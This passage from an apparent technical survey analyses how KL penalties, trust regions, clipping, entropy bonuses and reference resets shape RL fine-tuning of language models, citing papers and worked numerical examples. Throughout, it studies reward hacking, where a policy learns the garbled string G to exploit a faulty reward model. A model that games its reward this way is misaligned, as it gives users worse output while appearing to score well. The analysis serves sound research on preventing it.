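Stale data also arises unintentionally. Large systems that trained agents to play video games had run into the problem by 2021, and it has since become routine in training language models to reason. Responses vary so much in length that many processors would sit idle if they all waited for the longest one in a batch. Asynchronous systems avoid this by running generation and training at the same time, so the policy may have been updated several times before a response reaches the trainer.

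In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) adopted the separated objective for this purpose. Their system interrupts generation to load new weights, so different versions of the model may write different parts of one response. They prove that such a response is equivalent to a sample from a single behavior policy, whose probabilities the system can record token by token. A running average of the weights would take too many computing resources for large models, so the proximal policy is the model just before each training step. They report training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, with equal or better final results on mathematics and programming.

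That choice still requires an extra pass through the model at every step to compute the anchor's probabilities. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid it by interpolating between the behavior policy and the current policy:

log π_prox = (1/d) log π_behav + (1 − 1/d) log π,

where d is the number of updates since the model generated the data, for d of at least 1. It follows that π/π_prox = (π/π_behav)^(1/d). A clip at 1.2 then applies to the d-th root of the total change, so if the data is eight updates old, the policy may have moved by a factor of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3, before clipping starts. The allowance is the same as a factor of 1.2 per update, compounded, which makes this about as literal a speed limit as one could write.

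On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the interpolated anchor scored 0.623 in 14.5 hours, computing the anchor in full scored 0.627 in 16.1 hours, and synchronous training scored 0.443 in 26.2 hours. The number of updates measures distance only roughly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) observes that a response may span many versions of the model, yet its likelihood under the current policy may not be very different from when it was generated.

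Qi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the anchor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite the very small learning rates typical of language-model training. A method that anchored its trust region to probabilities recomputed by the trainer also collapsed, as did their own stable algorithm when they changed only its anchor to these recomputed probabilities.

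The likely reason is that large language models usually generate text with one piece of software and are trained with another, a complication absent from the Procgen tests. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. An anchor computed by the trainer limits how fast the trainer's version of the policy changes, but not the gap between that version and the one generating the text. This gap kept growing in the failed runs. Anchoring to the probabilities recorded during generation controls it directly.

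This does not overturn the earlier result, since Li and colleagues' fully computed anchor did not collapse, although it produced some very large importance weights at the 8-billion scale. It does show that "any recent policy" is too broad when the trainer's information about how the data were generated is inaccurate. At least one released model was trained using the recorded probabilities. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing each token's new probability with the recorded one and excluding the token from the update if the ratio is too high or too low.

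### What counts as a large change

Qi and colleagues have recently questioned whether a probability ratio is the right quantity to limit when the vocabulary is large. In one of their examples, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, just inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although almost a fifth of the total probability has moved. In the other, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so clipping blocks any further increase, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved.

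Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would push the policy further from the old policy and an estimate of the divergence is already above a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. *TROLL* (2025) also describes clipping as a crude approximation and replaces it with a projection that keeps each next-token distribution within a set KL divergence of the old one.

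In tests with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than clipped baselines. Qi and colleagues traced the instability in their smaller experiment to at most 0.5% of updates, in which training on a bad response cut a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates stabilized training, but blocking only cuts of more than 0.8 did not.

This matters for the pretrained model's knowledge because of rare tokens. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and training became markedly more efficient, presumably because some of those tokens begin useful new lines of reasoning. But G in the running example is also rare, with a probability of 0.0001. With a strict ratio clip at 1.2, G would take 26 updates to reach 0.01, whereas a rule based on absolute probability could allow that in one. The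 looser rule saves time if the reward is accurate for rare responses, but it lets the policy reach the exploit sooner if the reward is wrong.

The evidence so far with learned rewards is encouraging but limited. Qi and colleagues trained two chat models against a reward model fitted to human preferences, and DPPO reached higher learned rewards than GRPO, a widely used PPO variant that compares responses to the same prompt. Higher learned rewards alone could reflect exploitation of the reward model. But a Qwen model trained with DPPO also won 80.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so at least some of the gain carried over to a chat benchmark it had not trained on.

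## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds τH(π) to the objective, where τ is the weight of the bonus and H(π) is the average of −log π(y) over answers y sampled from the policy π. Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and highest when it gives every answer equally often. Trainers usually add the bonus to keep the policy exploring, but it also pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution, regardless of the pretrained model's distribution.

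### A penalty with a uniform anchor

Suppose there are n possible actions, and let u be the uniform policy, which gives each of them probability 1/n. Then

KL(π||u) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/(1/n)) = log n + Σ π(y) log π(y) = log n − H(π).

Entropy is therefore log n minus the divergence from the uniform policy, and

E[r] + τH(π) = E[r] − τ KL(π||u) + τ log n.

The last term is a constant, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a fixed anchor, like the penalty toward ρ, except that the anchor is uniform. The optimum follows from the tilted distribution. The anchor's probability is 1/n for every response, so it cancels, leaving

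π_τ(y) = exp(r(y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(y′)/τ).

The reference policy ρ does not appear. It may be where training starts, but it has no effect on which policy is best.

For the four responses, with learned rewards of 1, 2, 0 and 3, the weights at τ = 1 are 2.718, 7.389, 1 and 20.09. Dividing by their sum gives the τ = 1 row below:

| τ | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.865 |
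| 1 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.276 | 0.142 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.261 | 0.214 | 0.289 |

With the entropy bonus, the garbled string G has a probability of 0.644, compared with 0.0005 under a fixed-prior penalty at β = 1. A larger τ doesn't solve the problem, because G has the highest learned reward and therefore the largest of the four weights at any τ. Its probability falls toward one quarter as τ grows but never below it. Raising β in the fixed-prior penalty would bring G's probability back toward the 0.0001 that the pretrained model gave it.

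A trainer who monitored only entropy would miss this. The reference policy has an entropy of 0.90 nats and the optimal policy at τ = 1 has 0.95, so the two would look about equally varied, although nearly two thirds of the optimal policy's output is garbled.

The fixed-prior KL penalty and the entropy bonus also have different limits when several responses tie for the highest reward. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the pretrained model's relative probabilities for the tied responses. As τ goes to zero, the optimal policy under the entropy bonus makes them all equally likely, even if the pretrained model gave some of them very low probability. This could be an advantage if the reward is reliable and the pretrained model assigns too little probability to good solutions.

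The literature often treats entropy bonuses and KL penalties as one regularizer. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, penalize divergence from a reference policy and call the result the entropy-regularized or KL-regularized reward. They show that the reward lost to regularization is at most τ times the divergence of a reward-maximizing policy from the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, this is at most τ log n. For small τ, the loss is much smaller than this bound because it shrinks exponentially in 1/τ. In the example, it is 0.0068 at τ = 0.2 and 0.000045 at τ = 0.1. This small loss is not a benefit here, because the reward is faulty and the policy earns it by answering G.

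Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assumes a uniform prior over actions and correctly notes that this loses no generality, because one can include any other prior ρ in the reward. But an ordinary reward model does not contain ρ, so it has to be added explicitly.

### What the bonus is for

Entropy bonuses were developed for problems that usually had no ρ worth preserving. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) traces them to Williams and Peng (1991) and names A3C, a 2016 algorithm for training agents in games and simulated control, among the later methods that used them. They address the problem that a policy can only reinforce actions it samples. If it finds a mediocre action first, it makes that action more likely, samples the alternatives less, and may settle on it before trying the best one.

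Shen proves a bound that explains why getting stuck can be hard to reverse. For a policy that sets its probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the entropy. When entropy is nearly zero, so is the gradient, and learning stops even if the policy is bad. The policy can then remain far from the best one if it gives the best responses very little probability. The entropy bonus keeps some randomness in the policy, which prevents the gradient from vanishing. In a game with ten possible moves, this randomness does little harm because the player can usually continue after a random move.

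### This step's entropy and future entropy

Two different methods go by the name of entropy regularization. One adds the entropy of the policy's choice at each step to the training loss. The other, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, treats entropy as a kind of reward, so that an action earns credit for the randomness it makes possible later. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives the usual objective for the second method:

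E[Σ_i γ^(i−t) (r_i + τ H(π(·|s_i)))], summed over steps i from t onward.

A step's "soft return" is then its discounted future reward plus τ times the improbability, −log π(a|s), of the actions taken.

An entropy bonus on the current step only and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can produce different policies. For example, suppose the first token is L or R. L ends the response, while R leads to a choice among eight endings, and all nine complete responses earn the same reward. With a bonus on the current step only, L and R have equal value, so the policy picks L half the time and each of the eight longer responses one sixteenth of the time. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the value of R is higher by τ log 8 because it includes the entropy bonus from the later choice. The policy therefore picks R eight times as often as L, and each of the nine responses has probability 1/9.

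Only the second method maximizes the entropy of whole responses. Its gradient, which Shen derives in an appendix, multiplies the update for each token by the improbability of that token and all the tokens after it. Most of the language-model experiments below use the first method, which pulls each next-token distribution toward uniform without crediting a token for its effect on the entropy of later tokens.

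### Counting strings

In text, the number of possible responses is enormous and very few of them make sense. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁴, or about 10¹¹³, strings of 24 tokens. Suppose, generously, that 10³⁰ of them are sensible, that all the sensible ones earn one reward, and that all the others earn a lower one. Under the maximum-entropy optimum, the odds of a sensible response are

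(10³⁰/10¹¹³) × exp(reward advantage/τ).

The sensible strings hold half the probability when their reward exceeds that of the other strings by τ times the logarithm of the ratio of other strings to sensible ones, or about 190τ. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, τ has to be below about 0.005 for the sensible strings to reach that share.

The threshold grows with the length of the text. If longer texts have the same proportion of sensible continuations per token, it rises by about 7.9τ for every token. Practitioners often use values of τ around 0.001. At that value, a reward of 1 is enough only up to about 126 tokens, and reasoning models write thousands.

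A fixed-prior penalty avoids this because it weights strings by their probability under ρ instead of equally. If the pretrained model produces nonsense 1% of the time, sensible responses start with 99% of the probability, however many nonsensical strings exist.

Shen's bound on the shortfall in reward caused by a bonus contains the same quantity. The shortfall can be up to τ times the logarithm of the ratio of all responses to optimal ones, plus a term that shrinks with training. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

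Language model training starts at ρ rather than at a uniform policy, the bonus is small, and the run may end after a few hundred steps, long before the policy gets near this optimum. The optimum therefore describes the direction in which the bonus pulls the policy, but a short run can stop close to ρ. How far the policy moves is an empirical question, and the answer depends sharply on τ.

An entropy bonus can push a pretrained model all the way to the uniform distribution. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a plain bonus and no fixed-prior penalty. Entropy stayed under control at τ = 0.001 but exploded by step 40 at τ = 0.005. On a contest problem, the original model had concentrated its first-token probability on a few meaningful choices, whereas the trained model spread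 it almost evenly over the whole vocabulary and wrote mostly meaningless text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report a run at τ = 0.05 in which entropy reached its upper limit, the value for a uniform distribution.

Hu and colleagues attribute the entropy explosion to the size of the vocabulary. Of a Qwen model's 152,064 tokens, on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million, and the logarithmic factor in the entropy term is largest for all the rest. They acknowledge that this factor measures pressure on the probabilities and does not predict the actual update. In a softmax, the push on a token's score is also multiplied by the token's probability, so the direct push on any single rare token is tiny. The explosion therefore probably depends on the network's shared weights, because one change to them can flatten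 the distribution at many positions at once.

The rise in entropy also reinforces itself. Once the later tokens in a response are random, the answer will be wrong whatever the earlier tokens are, so the reward no longer favours one token over another and only the bonus is left. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in GRPO whenever every attempt at a problem fails. The attempts' advantages are all zero, so unless the trainer discards the group, the reward does nothing to counter the bonus.

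### Entropy collapse

People keep trying the bonus because entropy tends to fall very quickly without it. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) documented this in eleven open models from four families, trained with three algorithms and no fixed-prior penalty. According to a summary of the paper, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in that time. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is the validation score and H is the entropy. If the fit holds, the score can't exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero.

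*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, describes the collapse as a feedback loop. Reinforcing successes concentrates the policy, which then finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set. The loop is not inevitable. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive the change in entropy from one update and find that it depends on how advantages line up with log-probabilities. Making a likely token more likely sharpens the distribution, while making a rare one more likely flattens it. Since a pretrained model's likely tokens are often the right ones, updates usually sharpen the distribution.

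Both effects occur in the four-response example. Under the previous section's exact updates with η = 1, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.24 nats after four updates, as the policy concentrates on B. It then rises to 0.70 nats after eight updates, entirely because the policy is learning the exploit, G, which was rare.

Step limits also affect entropy, although their formulas contain no entropy term. Park, Kim and colleagues show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that clipping the updates for bad actions raises entropy and clipping the updates for good ones lowers it. Jin, Gao and colleagues varied the clipping range on the same kind of Qwen mathematics model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the collapse and even increased entropy,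 because it let the probabilities of rare successful tokens grow further. Lowering the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse worse. More updates per batch sped up whichever trend was under way, and less varied training data lowered entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format whose rounding errors bias the probability ratio upward. Good actions then reach the upper clip too soon and bad ones reach the lower clip too late, which lowers entropy. A team could easily attribute the resulting entropy collapse to the reward instead.

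It is harder to establish whether low entropy causes poor results. Petrenko and colleagues report that accuracy tracks a model's entropy throughout training better than it tracks the final entropy, which suggests that exploration matters while the model is still learning. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and average score depended on the benchmark. With training only on mathematics, the correlation was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME contest and −0.89 on a programming benchmark.

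### Weak gains from plain bonuses

Adding an entropy bonus usually doesn't help much, which suggests that entropy collapse isn't the main obstacle or that the bonus is a poor remedy for it. With a coefficient of τ = 0.001, Jiang and colleagues' model averaged 44.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% without a bonus, and the bonus had little effect on entropy. A coefficient five times larger ruined the model.

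In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of an entropy bonus depends on response length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With responses capped at 512 tokens on MATH or 32 on Countdown, bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With a cap of 4,096 or more on MATH, every bonus they tried reduced accuracy. On Countdown, a bonus of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token cap and by 64.1 points, to zero, with a 512-token cap.

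Their explanation is that the bonus gives invalid tokens a little probability at every step. If that probability totals ε per step and one invalid token ruins the response, the chance of generating T tokens without one is (1−ε)^T. At ε = 0.001, that is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. This overstates the damage, since models can sometimes recover from an invalid token, but it fits the pattern of the bonus helping short responses and hurting long ones.

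Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence that entropy bonuses can help. They compute the bonus over the whole vocabulary but apply it only when entropy falls below its level before training, and they raise or lower its weight by a fixed amount at each step. Entropy dropped at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, which had plateaued early. Small fixed bonuses also made the model less overconfident in wrong answers. Much of the trouble with plain bonuses may therefore come from keeping the weight constant while the policy changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes strong results both with and without explicit bonuses and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context.

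### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

A more direct response to the counting problem is to stop rewarding the model for putting probability on nonsensical tokens. Huang and colleagues' method, trust region entropy (TRE), calculates entropy only over the tokens the model currently rates most likely. Despite the name, this "trust region" is a set of tokens, not a limit on the size of an update. One version keeps the two most likely tokens, and the other keeps the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. The method rescales the probabilities within the set to sum to one, then rewards their entropy. By the identity at the start of this section, the anchor is still uniform, but over a handful of tokens instead of 150,000.

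Shen's method, AEnt, similarly drops the least likely tokens and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts the bonus to likely tokens and to the positions where the model is least certain, such as the start of a new step in an argument. It also penalizes entropy that moves away from its initial level, instead of always rewarding higher entropy.

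The scores below are percentages correct. Those from Jiang and colleagues and from Shen are averages over five and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Experiment | No bonus | Plain bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen math 7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Shen, Qwen math 1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Shen, distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MATH, 1.5B | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
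| Huang and colleagues, MATH, 7B | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, Countdown, 1.5B | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Countdown, 7B | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

The plain bonus changes scores by less than a point in either direction, while the restricted versions score about one to three points higher than no bonus. The pattern is consistent, but each row comes from the inventors of the restricted method, and Shen chose each algorithm's best checkpoint by its test scores. Other laboratories have not always reproduced gains of this size. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, reports that KL-Cov, Cui and colleagues' method for holding back the updates that reduce entropy most, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 38.6% to 40.6%. But when Hu and colleagues retrained the same base model, KL-Cov scored 39.3% and ordinary GRPO scored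 41.2%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the restriction. In one of Shen's settings, AEnt drops only the least likely third of the vocabulary, which leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy by 0.4 nats. TRE multiplies its bonus by a factor that makes up for the smaller set. With two tokens in the set, the factor is about 17, so the restricted bonus is much stronger than the plain one. Jiang and colleagues tested SIREN with one part removed at a time. Removing the restriction to likely tokens lowered the average from 46.1% to 43.1%. The average fell to 30.6% when they removed the target level, because entropy rose far too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001. One likely reason is that the set of plausible tokens comes from the current policy, so the set grows as the policy flattens, and the bonus has more tokens to spread probability over.

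This dependence on the current policy also limits what a restricted bonus can preserve. At the start of training, the plausible tokens are the ones the pretrained model makes likely, so the bonus uses what that model learned. But if training later makes a bad token likely, that token joins the set and the bonus helps keep it there. A target entropy level such as SIREN's uses only one number from the pretrained model, and as the four responses showed, a policy whose responses are mostly garbled can have nearly the same entropy as ρ.

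Almost all of these experiments use automatic checks of correctness, which leave little room for a response like G. The exception is Huang and colleagues' test on general instructions, which used a learned reward. TRE raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 3.24 to 3.88, while a plain bonus lowered it slightly. But they trained the model on this same score and explicitly set reward hacking aside, so the gain could reflect better answers or a more thorough search for the reward model's mistakes.

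Hu and colleagues instead encourage variety by appending a random seed number to the prompt for half of the attempts during training. They reward entropy on the unseeded prompts, at half weight, and penalize it on the seeded ones, so that different seeds should lead to different solutions while each solution stays coherent. On four models, average scores across five mathematics benchmarks were 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO. The method still rewards entropy over the full vocabulary on the unseeded prompts, and they report that giving this term full weight destabilizes training.

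## Cases where one regularizer turns into another

A fixed-prior penalty, a trust region and an entropy bonus can all take the form of a KL divergence from some policy, so a KL term alone doesn't show which of them a system uses. One way to tell is by the policy that training would converge to if it ran indefinitely with exact updates. With a fixed-prior penalty, that policy gives up some reward to stay near the pretrained model. With a trust region, it reaches the maximum reward. With an entropy bonus, it gives up some reward for randomness, regardless of what the pretrained model had learned.

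The names used in the literature don't reliably identify the regularizer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty toward a fixed reference "the standard trust-region formulation of RL" and derives the tilted distribution as its unique optimum. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more usefully sorts KL methods by anchor, grouping those with a uniform prior under entropy maximization and placing TRPO and PPO among those that limit the divergence between successive policies.

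Most of the policies in this section have the form ρ(y) exp(w r(y)), rescaled to sum to one, where w is the weight on the reward. With a fixed-prior penalty, w stops at 1/β. Each exact step-limited update adds η to w, so w grows without limit. In the four-response example, the garbled string G becomes more probable than the good answer B when w reaches about 8. Most borderline cases can therefore be classified by whether w stops growing.

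### Penalties, limits and the direction of KL

A designer can replace the penalty β KL(π||ρ) with a hard limit, KL(π||ρ) ≤ δ. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) write the usual RLHF objective this way in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*. This limit resembles TRPO's constraint, but its centre, ρ, never moves. The best policy within the limit is again a tilted distribution, with β chosen so that the divergence equals δ. In the example, limits of 0.163 and 1.31 nats give the optima for β = 1 and β = 0.2 respectively, and further training doesn't move the policy away from the optimum for its limit.

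The two forms do differ, because doubling every reward changes the penalized optimum but not the optimum inside a hard limit. A loose enough limit also has no effect. A policy that always answers G is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, from ρ, so any limit above that permits it, whereas under a penalty with any positive β the optimal policy still gives other answers some probability.

Replacing a penalty on divergence from the previous policy with a limit on that divergence changes only the learning rate, as Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*.

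The direction of the divergence matters more, but it doesn't settle the classification either. Suppose the penalty is β KL(ρ||π), with the fixed reference policy first. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y) = β ρ(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. This optimum still depends on ρ, and training longer doesn't change it, so the term is still a fixed-prior penalty. It is a much weaker defence against G, though. At β = 1, G gets a probability of 0.367, compared with 0.0005 under the usual direction. KL(ρ||π) mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning responses that ρ produces, and adding a response that ρ almost never produces costs little. Keeping G below 1% takes a β of about 1.6 in this direction and about 0.29 in the usual one.

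If the previous policy replaces ρ, each update multiplies the odds of the best response against any other by (λ − r(other))/(λ − r(best)), which is always greater than 1. With a step-size parameter η, this factor is at least 1 + η(r(best) − r(other)). The odds therefore grow without limit and the policy converges to the maximum reward, as it does with the divergence in the other direction.

### A uniform reference, and references in between

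A fixed-prior penalty with a uniform ρ is an entropy bonus, and there are also cases in between. Slocum and colleagues' objective weights the two parts of the KL penalty separately, which in effect raises ρ to a power. With the reward weight held at 1, G's probability is 0.0005 when the power is 1, 0.030 when it is one half, and 0.644 when it is zero. A designer who flattens the reference to encourage variety therefore also weakens the protection against garbled text.

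### One algorithm with two priors

A small change to the algebra of Ψ-learning turns its step limit into a fixed-prior penalty. The method comes from *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012), which treats control as Bayesian inference, with the current policy as the prior. Each iteration finds the policy closest to the resulting posterior, and that policy becomes the next prior. For a single prompt, this is the update π_(n+1) ∝ π_n exp(ηr).

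Rawlik and colleagues proved that the expected cost converges to its minimum if the starting policy gives every action some probability. They also bounded how long the starting policy matters. Over N iterations, the average cost exceeds that of any chosen policy by at most

KL(chosen policy||starting policy)/(ηN).

In the example with η = 1, the policy that always answers G is 9.21 nats from ρ. After 100 updates, the average shortfall in learned reward relative to this policy is at most 0.092. The pretrained model's information about G therefore only delays the outcome, and the bound quantifies the delay.

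The theorem is about cost, so it doesn't determine which policy training reaches when several actions tie for best. In their 2010 report, Rawlik and colleagues had conjectured that the policy converges to the uniform distribution over the best actions. The one-prompt update shows that this can't hold in general. It multiplies the probabilities of tied responses by the same factor, so if they start at 90% and 10%, they stay in that ratio. A step limit can therefore preserve some of the pretrained model's preferences forever, but only those that don't reduce reward.

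In practice, Ψ-learning stores a number Ψ for each action and chooses actions in proportion to exp(Ψ). With a single prompt and η = 1, one full update is

Ψ(y) ← Ψ(y) − log Σ exp(Ψ(y′)) + r(y).

The first two terms on the right are the log-probability of y under the current policy. The stored number therefore already includes the previous policy, and every pass adds the reward again. Rawlik and colleagues note that Ψ goes to minus infinity for every suboptimal action.

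Jaques and colleagues' version, the one that fine-tuned the melody network, replaces those first two terms with log ρ(y) from the frozen network:

Ψ(y) ← log ρ(y) + r(y).

Repeating this update doesn't change the result, so after eight passes the fixed-prior version still gives G a probability of 0.0005, while the original algorithm gives it 0.498.

A moving prior doesn't always lead to the lowest average cost. Rawlik and colleagues also studied an iteration that uses the exact posterior over actions as the next policy. When outcomes are random, it converges to the minimum of a risk-sensitive objective, −(1/η) log E[exp(−η × cost)]. Suppose one action costs 0.9 for certain and another costs 0 or 2 with equal chance. The gamble costs more on average, but at η = 1 its value under this objective is 0.57, lower than the certain action's 0.9, so the iteration converges to always choosing the gamble.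 Text generation usually avoids this problem because each token determines the next context exactly. The problem could arise when a model calls tools or talks to a user whose replies are unpredictable.

### Resetting the reference

Some trainers keep the penalty toward a reference policy but replace the reference every so often with a copy of the learner. Between resets, this is a fixed-prior penalty. To see what it does over a whole run, suppose that each phase of training converges before the next reset. Each phase then multiplies its reference by exp(r(y)/β), just as an exact step-limited update multiplies the previous policy by exp(ηr(y)), so after n phases

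π_n(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(nr(y)/β).

If the trainer stops resetting after n phases, the result is the same as using a single penalty of weight β/n toward the original model. If the resets continue forever, the weight on the reward grows without limit and the policy approaches the unregularized optimum. At β = 0.3 in the example, G's probability reaches 88% by the end of the third phase.

Frequent resets weaken the penalty within each phase too. Just after a reset, the learner and the reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. If the next reset comes before the learner has moved far from the reference, the penalty has hardly any effect.

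### Why resets can still help

Experiments suggest that resets do more than lower β indirectly, which is all they appear to do on this analysis. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. They used its preferences to train a smaller reward model, trained the policies against the smaller model, and checked the results with the gold model. This check shows when a rise in learned reward is a real improvement.

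The researchers reset the reference policy every 200 gradient steps. Both methods used GRPO, and the researchers tuned β separately for each. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference summaries.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
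| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one trained with a fixed reference. But the larger Qwen model did no better with resets. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, three sizes of Qwen model scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Resetting the reference in DPO didn't produce a similar gain on TL;DR either.

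Lowering β did not reproduce the improvement from resets. For the 1B Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five phases. The learned rewards were roughly similar at step 1,200, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in phase i, which gives the same ideal optimum as resets in every phase. This schedule beat a constant β but did worse than resets.

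The two methods are even closer than their shared optimum suggests. If the earlier phases have converged, substituting the formula for π_(i−1) gives

E[r] − β KL(π||π_(i−1)) = i × (E[r] − (β/i) KL(π||ρ)) + constant.

The objective with resets is the scheduled objective multiplied by i. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, adjusts for the size of the gradient, so scaling the objective makes little difference. Most of the gap in results must therefore come from phases that ended short of their optimum.

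That fits one of Ackermann and colleagues' explanations, which is that the penalty keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous phase, while a schedule doesn't. The exact optimum raises G's probability in every phase, but a real learner that has never sampled G hasn't reinforced it. The copied reference therefore still gives G a very low probability, and the full β applies to any move toward it. Under the schedule, the penalty on that move shrinks with each phase. Resets can therefore carry forward what training has found without the reward model's untested errors. This protection depends on incomplete learning, so it could disappear in a longer run or with a better optimizer.

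In their other explanation, Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward, and that long phases between resets steer training toward flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the policy's sensitivity to small random changes in its weights and the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries. Longer phases also generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. However, their theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which is quite different from choosing tokens, and they acknowledge that the reward model can also be wrong in a flat region.

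### Resets in long reasoning runs

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets for a different reason, in prolonged training of reasoning models. Its KL penalty maintained entropy and made training more stable, but as training went on, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the policy's updates shrank. The paper therefore periodically copied a recent version of the learner into the reference and reinitialized the optimizer, which allowed the model to keep improving.

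With a fixed-prior penalty, updates should shrink as the policy nears its optimum, where the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel. Resetting the reference policy moved that optimum. This is reasonable if the reward is a reliable check and the original β was too strict. But the paper also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious rewards, and each reset allows the policy to move further from the original model.

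*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues for resets on grounds of efficiency. Its central quantity is coverage, the expected number of attempts a policy needs to produce a highest-reward response. In its one-prompt example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average. Plain gradient ascent on the reward makes the highest-reward response exponentially rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty's weight must be of order ε to let the policy get within ε of the maximum reward, and a weight that small is too weak to preserve coverage during training.

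This is compatible with the smooth path of the exact step-limited updates, because a step along the exact gradient differs from an exact update. Under plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy, a response's score rises in proportion to its current probability. At the start of the four-response example, B's score rises about 1,300 times as fast as G's, although G has the higher reward. Once B dominates, G's probability falls. Exact step-limited updates instead raise G's log-probability more than any other response's from the first step.

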